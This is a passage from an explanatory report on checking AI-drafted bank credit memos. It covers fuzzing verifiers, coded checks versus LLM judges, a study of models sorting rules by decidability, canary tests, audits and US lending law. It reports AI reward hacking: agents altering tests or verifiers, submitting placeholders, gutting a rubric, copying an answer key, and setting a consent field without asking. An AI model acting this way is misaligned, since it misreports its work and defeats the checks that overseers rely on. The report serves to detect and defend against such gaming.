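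*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing a verifier to find such defects before training a model against it. In fuzzing, a program feeds the verifier many odd or malformed inputs and records which ones pass. One of the paper's examples is a verifier that treats a program's printed output as evidence of correctness, so it can reward code that doesn't do its job. A bank could fuzz its own verifier with a blank DSCR, a negative add-back or a loan term of zero. Testing with an empty reply would also have exposed the parser in Wahi's prototype that rewarded a gutted rubric.

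*The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that coding agents may earn a reward by modifying the tests or the verifier itself, so an agent with enough access doesn't need to find a bug to exploit.

### Locating an error and fixing it

Code can fail in all these ways, but when it accepts something wrong, a programmer can trace the error to a line or a missing rule and fix it, which isn't possible with an LLM judge.

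Afoud and Wu's agent once submitted a placeholder, a pair of brackets with dots in between, instead of an answer. It passed all seven gates on final answers, but an LLM judge caught it. Adding a gate for this error took three lines of code. They recommend running a judge while building a system, turning each kind of error it repeatedly catches into a coded check, and then keeping the judge only for questions of meaning that code can't express. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) does something similar with tests. Its verifier searches for inputs that expose wrong programs that the existing suite passed, and developers can then add those inputs to the suite.

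By contrast, Wahi tried six times to repair an LLM judge by rewriting its prompt. Most of the rewrites changed the result by a case or two in either direction, and nobody could tell which sentence was responsible. A new coded rule can also have unwanted effects, such as rejecting good memos, but the bank can find them by running the old and new versions on the same files and comparing the verdicts.

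Someone still has to notice the error first. Analysts and borrowers tend to complain about wrong rejections, but nobody is likely to complain about a wrong acceptance until the loan goes bad. The bank therefore has to sample accepted memos and have a person check them against the file.

Suppose such a review finds the seven-year loan whose main contract ends in year five. The bank writes a rule about contract dates and runs it over every memo the verifier has accepted. If the bank has kept the files and recorded the contract dates, it gets an exact list of the other loans with the same problem.

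## Which parts of a credit assessment can be checked by code, and what becomes of the rest?

A contract's end date is a fact that code can read from the file. Whether the customer will renew is a forecast, and two good analysts with the same file could disagree about it. Credit memos constantly mix facts and forecasts, sometimes within one sentence, so a bank has to separate them before deciding what to check with code.

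A rule is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. "The DSCR is at least 1.25" is decidable once the bank has chosen a definition of DSCR, while "the mitigants are adequate" is not. Decidability doesn't depend on difficulty. Recomputing forty ratios by hand is tedious but takes no interpretation. Any banker would worry about a finance director who had just resigned without explanation, but deciding how much to worry takes judgment.

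### Sorting the memo's claims

The table takes claims that might appear in the manufacturer's memo and splits each into a part that code can check and a part that needs judgment. Some of the details are invented for this table.

| Claim | What code can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Audited EBITDA was 2.4m | The figure matches the accounts | Nothing |
| The DSCR is 1.09 | Recomputing it gives the same ratio | Nothing, under a fixed definition |
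| The request falls short of policy | 1.09 is below 1.25 | Whether to make an exception |
| The main customer's contract ends in five years | The signed contract has that date | Whether the customer will renew |
| A trade report forecasts falling prices | The report exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the memo's conclusion |
| The 0.35m relocation cost is an add-back | The register holds a document for that amount, and earlier accounts show no similar cost | Whether the cost is really a one-off |
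| A nine-year relationship offsets reliance on one customer | The date of the first invoice and the customer's share of sales | Whether the mitigant is adequate |
| The machinery covers the loan | The valuation's date and amount | What the machinery would fetch in a forced sale |
| The management is capable | Directors' years in post and any past insolvencies | How well they run the company |
| The sector outlook is stable | The dates and figures of the sources | The outlook itself |

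Code can do most of the checking of figures, ratios, limits and dates. It can check very little of what the memo concludes about the sector outlook or the quality of management, although a wrong date or an invented source would still undermine those conclusions.

Add-backs show how to handle a mixed claim. An officer decides once whether to accept a document, outside the loop and without reading the generator's explanation, and the bank's register records the decision. Code then looks up the document in the register. This check still depends on the officer's judgment, although the lookup makes the whole question seem decidable by code. A bank could handle other mixed claims the same way, for instance by having an officer record whether a valuer is acceptable.

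Turning the remaining judgments into rules as well can create new proxies. For example, a bank could define capable management as having a finance director with at least ten years' experience. Code could easily check that, but a company could satisfy the rule by hiring someone who is about to retire.

### Can a model draw the line?

Credit officers can sort the claims in one memo template by hand. Sorting by hand is harder when an agent has to follow thousands of rules written by other people, so designers may want a model to do it. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can.

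A model that decides which requirements to check with code and which to send to a judge can make two opposite mistakes. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the two dates, so a model that sends this check to a judge is *under-claiming*, which wastes money but at least shows up in the computing bill. Whether a conflict is *material* takes judgment, and a model that sends this question to code is *over-claiming*. The code might then pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict, leaving the firm with a record of compliance that nobody had assessed and no sign of the mistake.

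Rhodes collected 832 separate conditions. Some came from public test sets where the answer is obvious, some from a synthetic set, and others from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers. The remaining 73 came from the rules of a deployed credit agent. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B) labelled each condition as decidable or as needing judgment. Including the later variations in wording, the labelling took about 22,000 model calls.

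The models agreed almost perfectly on the obvious cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On the AI Act and FINRA conditions, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The table shows how often each model made each mistake. Three of the figures (6%, 12% and 24%) follow from the precision and coverage that Rhodes reports.

| Model | Regulations: judgment labelled decidable | Regulations: decidable labelled judgment | Credit agent: judgment labelled decidable |
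|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the regulations and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a bank couldn't pick a safe model by testing it on a different set of rules. All four models over-claimed more on the credit agent's rules than on the regulations. Rhodes's explanation is that such rules look mechanical because they mention data fields by name.

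A unanimous vote didn't solve the problem either. All four models labelled 41 of the 73 credit conditions decidable, but seven of those needed judgment. Claude Opus made this error on only seven conditions in total, so the other three models also made it on those seven.

The credit agent's percentages should be read with care, because only 24 of its conditions counted as needing judgment. The agent's own rule-set marked 20 of those as needing both a check and a judge, and Rhodes counted them all as judgment. A model that called one of these 20 decidable was partly right. Counting them as judgment still makes sense, because code that settles only part of a condition shouldn't certify the whole. But the result is mostly about mixed rules, like the one on add-backs, and the remedy is to split them. Of the four conditions that needed judgment alone, GPT-4o called three decidable and Claude Opus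 called one decidable.

### Would clearer instructions help?

Rhodes also gave the models a much longer rubric, with a decision procedure and eight worked examples. The share of AI Act conditions on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across the AI Act and FINRA, the models became unanimous on 71 conditions they had previously disputed, but their new answers were right on only 58% of them, while labelling all 71 decidable would have been right on 75%.

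Replacing the eight examples with eight other correct ones changed which conditions the models agreed on, and the new consensus was 76% accurate. On the credit agent's rules, the longer rubric left disagreement at 33%.

Rhodes compares this with psychiatry, which wrote more explicit diagnostic criteria to get clinicians to agree. Critics say that greater agreement did not make the diagnoses more valid. A bank that writes a longer guide for its models could easily make the same mistake, because agreement is easier to measure than correctness.

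Reasoning before answering didn't help in the one case tested. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek family wrongly labelled 92% of the credit agent's judgment conditions as decidable. The model is small, so this doesn't show how a frontier reasoning model would do.

### A consent field that the agent fills in

One of the credit agent's rules forbids it from setting the `customer_consent_logged` field to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can't verify consent by reading this field, because the agent itself writes it. If the agent sets the field to true without asking the customer, the code will report that the customer consented.

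A memo form would have the same flaw if the generator filled in a field called `add_backs_documented` and the verifier only checked for a "yes". Using a call recording that the agent can't alter would only partly fix the consent check, because someone may still have to decide whether what the customer said amounts to explicit consent.

### Why agreement with a judge certifies nothing

A designer who doesn't trust the models' labels could write the coded check anyway and see whether it agrees with an LLM judge. Rhodes did this for 173 AI Act conditions, comparing each check with a reference judge on one set of cases and then on a second, held-out set.

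Checks that agreed with the judge more often on the first set also agreed more often on the second, where agreement rose from 30% in the lowest band to 77% in the highest. But the share of conditions that were truly decidable varied between 56% and 79%, and didn't rise steadily with agreement.

Of the 43 conditions where the check and the judge had agreed perfectly on the first set, 79% were decidable. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict on every case, so a check that always returned that verdict would have matched it. Of the other 27, 18 (67%) were decidable, compared with 62% of all the conditions on which the judge's verdict varied.

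Rhodes writes that "agreement with an estimator cannot certify the absence of estimation." Suppose, for example, that a credit policy requires adequate mitigants, and a model writes code that passes any memo listing at least three. If the LLM judge also tends to approve such memos, it will agree with the code nearly every time, even though neither has assessed whether the mitigants are adequate.

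Twenty-seven conditions are too few to rule out that agreement is a modestly useful signal. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a judge that misses the same errors as the check will agree with it however many cases the designer runs.

### Testing what the check does

Rhodes replaced the judge with tests of how the check behaves. A model first turns a condition into named facts and a rule over those facts. When the check runs, a model reads the facts from the record and code applies the rule. The condition goes to code only if the check passes four tests:

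- **Structure.** The check can't be a single fact that restates the question. "Approve if `mitigants_adequate` is true" fails, because the model that fills in the fact would be making the whole judgment.
- **Groundedness.** The facts have to come from attested fields, which the agent can't alter. The consent check fails here.
- **Sensitivity.** Changing a fact must be able to change the verdict. For the DSCR, replacing earnings of 2.4m with 3.0m turns a fail into a pass.
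- **Invariance.** The verdict must stay the same when a fixed template rewords the record without changing its meaning.

A condition goes to a judge if it fails any of these, or if its check crashes or lacks a field it needs. A broken check therefore triggers a model call instead of letting a violation through.

The tests admitted 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions, and 17 of those were truly decidable. The tests therefore had 85% precision and removed 27% of the calls to a judge, while the unanimous vote had 83% precision and removed 56%. The tests rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had got wrong. Rhodes had hoped they would beat the vote's precision while removing about as many calls, but they removed less than half as many.

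The 85% precision is also uncertain, because it comes from only 20 conditions, of which 17 were decidable. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. Picking 20 conditions at random would give 67% precision on average, since 67% of the 73 conditions were decidable, so the experiment doesn't rule out a result no better than random picking.

One weakness is that establishing a fact can itself require a judgment. A check on one rule used the fact "agent gave restructuring advice", and applying that rule mostly means deciding what counts as advice. The model read the fact the same way every time, so rewording the record did not reveal the judgment. Rhodes then had the model extract each fact five times, but inconsistency between the extractions separated decidable conditions from judgments no better than chance. A check can also pass all four tests while covering only part of its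 rule. One of the credit agent's rules imposed three obligations, and the check covered only one.

These findings have other limitations. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models may sort rules better. The credit rules came from a single agent and concern its conduct, such as obtaining consent, rather than the analysis of borrowers. The 36 records used to test the checks were synthetic, and an LLM supplied the reference labels for the regulations. As a cross-check, a person labelled 53 whole FINRA rules. The models again agreed poorly on these, but all four erred mainly towards caution, so the opposite biases seen on the regulations didn't recur.

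For a bank with one memo template, the most practical approach is probably to have credit officers sort the claims by hand and use tests like these to look for mistakes. Groundedness seems the most useful of the four tests because it needs no statistics, only someone to check who can write to each field the code reads.

### Code first, then a judge, then an officer

Some of the memo will always need judgment. An LLM judge can help with that part as long as the loop doesn't stop on its verdict. One arrangement would be:

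1. Before drafting starts, the bank extracts the figures from attested documents and a person confirms them.
2. The generator writes a draft and the code checks it. A rejection by the code is final for that draft, whatever a judge thinks of it. After three rejections the file goes to a credit officer.
3. Once the code accepts a draft, an LLM judge records its own list of key facts and its own risk rating, then reads the memo and comments. The generator may revise the memo once, and the code checks the new version.
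4. A credit officer receives the memo with the code's results and the judge's remaining objections, and makes the decision.
5. Later, an auditor compares a random sample of accepted memos with their files. The generator and the judge never see the results.

With the invented loan, draft 1 passes the code checks. The judge flags too little coverage of mitigants, so the generator writes draft 2, which also passes. The judge may still flag the recommendation as a poor fit with the company's strengths, but that objection now goes to the officer instead of prompting draft 3. The officer gets a memo that gives a DSCR of 1.09 and recommends declining, plus an argument against declining. This is much better than the original loop, and better than requiring both verifiers to accept, which would have rejected all four drafts.

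The limit on retries matters because a generator with enough attempts can find gaps in the rules, as with the seven-year loan. Any change to the amount or term should therefore go to the officer, who can find out why it changed.

The credit officer is the least tested part of this process, and may skim memos that the code has already passed. It might help if the officer recorded a risk rating before seeing the judge's comments, for the same reason that it helps a judge, but nobody has measured this for credit officers.

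### Acceptance rules from a production system

Wahi runs a similar order of authority for changes to an agent's prompt. A change has to satisfy two conditions:

apply the edit only if the coded checks pass AND the LLM auditor approves

keep the edit only if new pass rate ≥ old pass rate

The coded checks are quite crude. They reject an edit that adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions, although a planned restructuring may change up to five. They also search for text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the edited prompt still works with the program that reads it. The auditor assesses what code can't, such as whether a new instruction states a general principle or just restates a test case.

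It also makes sense to run coded checks first because they take almost no compute. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and auditing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the evaluation took about 45 million.

Over about fifty rounds of tuning on ten sets of cases, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversions:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The edit lowered the pass rate | 6 |
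| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The six edits that lowered the pass rate are the best evidence for this design, because the LLM auditor had approved them all. One cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But counting all six slightly overstates the evidence. The placeholder seems to be the early incident that only a human audit caught, after the loop had selected it. Both edits with too many examples appear to have followed the optimizer's written guidance, which allowed three examples while the code allowed one.

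The second condition isn't fully deterministic either, because an LLM judge supplies some of the passes. An edit like the one that added stock phrases could still satisfy the condition.

Wahi also guards against memorised and leaked answers, partly with a frozen holdout. The program evaluates every case once, sets aside about a fifth with the same mix of passes and failures, and never changes the split. The models that diagnose and edit the prompt never see the held-out cases, and after each round the program reads only the overall pass rate on them. Sets of fewer than 20 cases have no holdout, and most larger sets hold back only four to eight cases. Wahi reasonably calls a holdout of this size a smoke alarm and not a measurement, since passing all eight cases would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

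The other defence is a test case that no honest agent can pass, which Wahi calls a canary. A perfect score on it triggers an investigation. For example, a bank could invent a loan file and store an expected DSCR of 1.47 that no calculation from the file gives. An agent that states 1.47 in its memo must have taken it from the answer key. The bank doesn't need to know how the agent cheated for the canary to work, but the canary would miss an agent that cheats only on ordinary cases.

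### How many memos should the bank audit?

A canary detects a leaked answer key, but someone has to compare memos with their files to estimate how many accepted memos are wrong.

Suppose the auditor checks 50 accepted memos, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If a share e of all accepted memos is wrong, the chance of drawing 50 correct ones is (1 − e)^50. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

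e = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

So a clean audit of 50 memos still allows an error rate of up to 5.8%. In a bank that accepts 1,000 memos a year, that could mean 58 wrong ones. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Memos checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

These figures assume the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 50 allows an error rate of 0.058 / 0.8, or 7.3%.

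The sample also has to be random. A bank has good reason to look more closely at memos that took several rounds, changed the loan's terms or barely cleared the minimum ratio. It should sample those separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the estimate for all memos.

When the audit finds a wrong memo, the bank should write a new rule. But it can't then use the same 50 memos to measure the improved system fairly, because it has just fixed the errors it happened to find in them. The bank needs a fresh sample for the next estimate.

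### What US law requires

Some of these records also serve a legal purpose. The main US statute on credit decisions, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers companies as well as individuals. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, the official interpretation of the rules under that Act, applies them to both commercial and personal credit and to every method of evaluating it.

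The duty to explain a refusal depends on the borrower's size. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a manual for the regulator's examiners, sets out the differences:

| Applicant | Notice of the decision | Reasons for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Within 30 days, and in writing if the lender refuses | The lender gives them, or tells the applicant of the right to ask |
| Business with revenue of $1m or less | Much the same, but the lender may give it orally | Much the same, with more options for the lender |
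| Business with revenue above $1m | Within a reasonable time, orally or in writing | In writing, if the business asks in writing within 60 days |

The manufacturer earns 2.4m, so if its figures are in dollars, its revenue must be above $1m. The bank would then have to give it written reasons only if it asked for them.

Any reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered. If one factor leads to an automatic refusal, the CFPB requires the lender to disclose it. If the lender combines a statistical score with a person's judgment, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed, or from both if a middling score led to the person's review.

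A bank therefore needs to record the reason for each refusal when it makes the decision. If an LLM writes the explanation afterwards, it could produce a convincing account of factors that nobody considered, and a judge that assesses only how well the explanation reads wouldn't detect this. For the manufacturer, the code's output already contains the reason, a DSCR of 1.09 against a minimum of 1.25.

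The Act also forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as sex, race or religion. When the applicant is a company, the CFPB extends this ban to the characteristics of its officers. This matters for judgments about management because the LLM judge may read the directors' names and biographies. In the test by Jajoo and colleagues, changing the stated gender altered some decisions. The ban on different treatment remains, although in April 2026 the CFPB removed from its rules the test for practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects.

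Lenders must generally keep records of business applications for 12 months and of consumer applications for 25 months. Twelve months is too short for a bank that wants to compare its memos with the outcomes of five-year loans.

US bank regulators have said less about how to test such a system. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that three agencies had revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risk that their models are wrong. The OCC states that the guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that the guidance no longer counts simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes as models. On that reading, the guidance formally covers neither the LLM judge nor the code that recomputes the DSCR, so the bank has to set its own standard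 for testing both.
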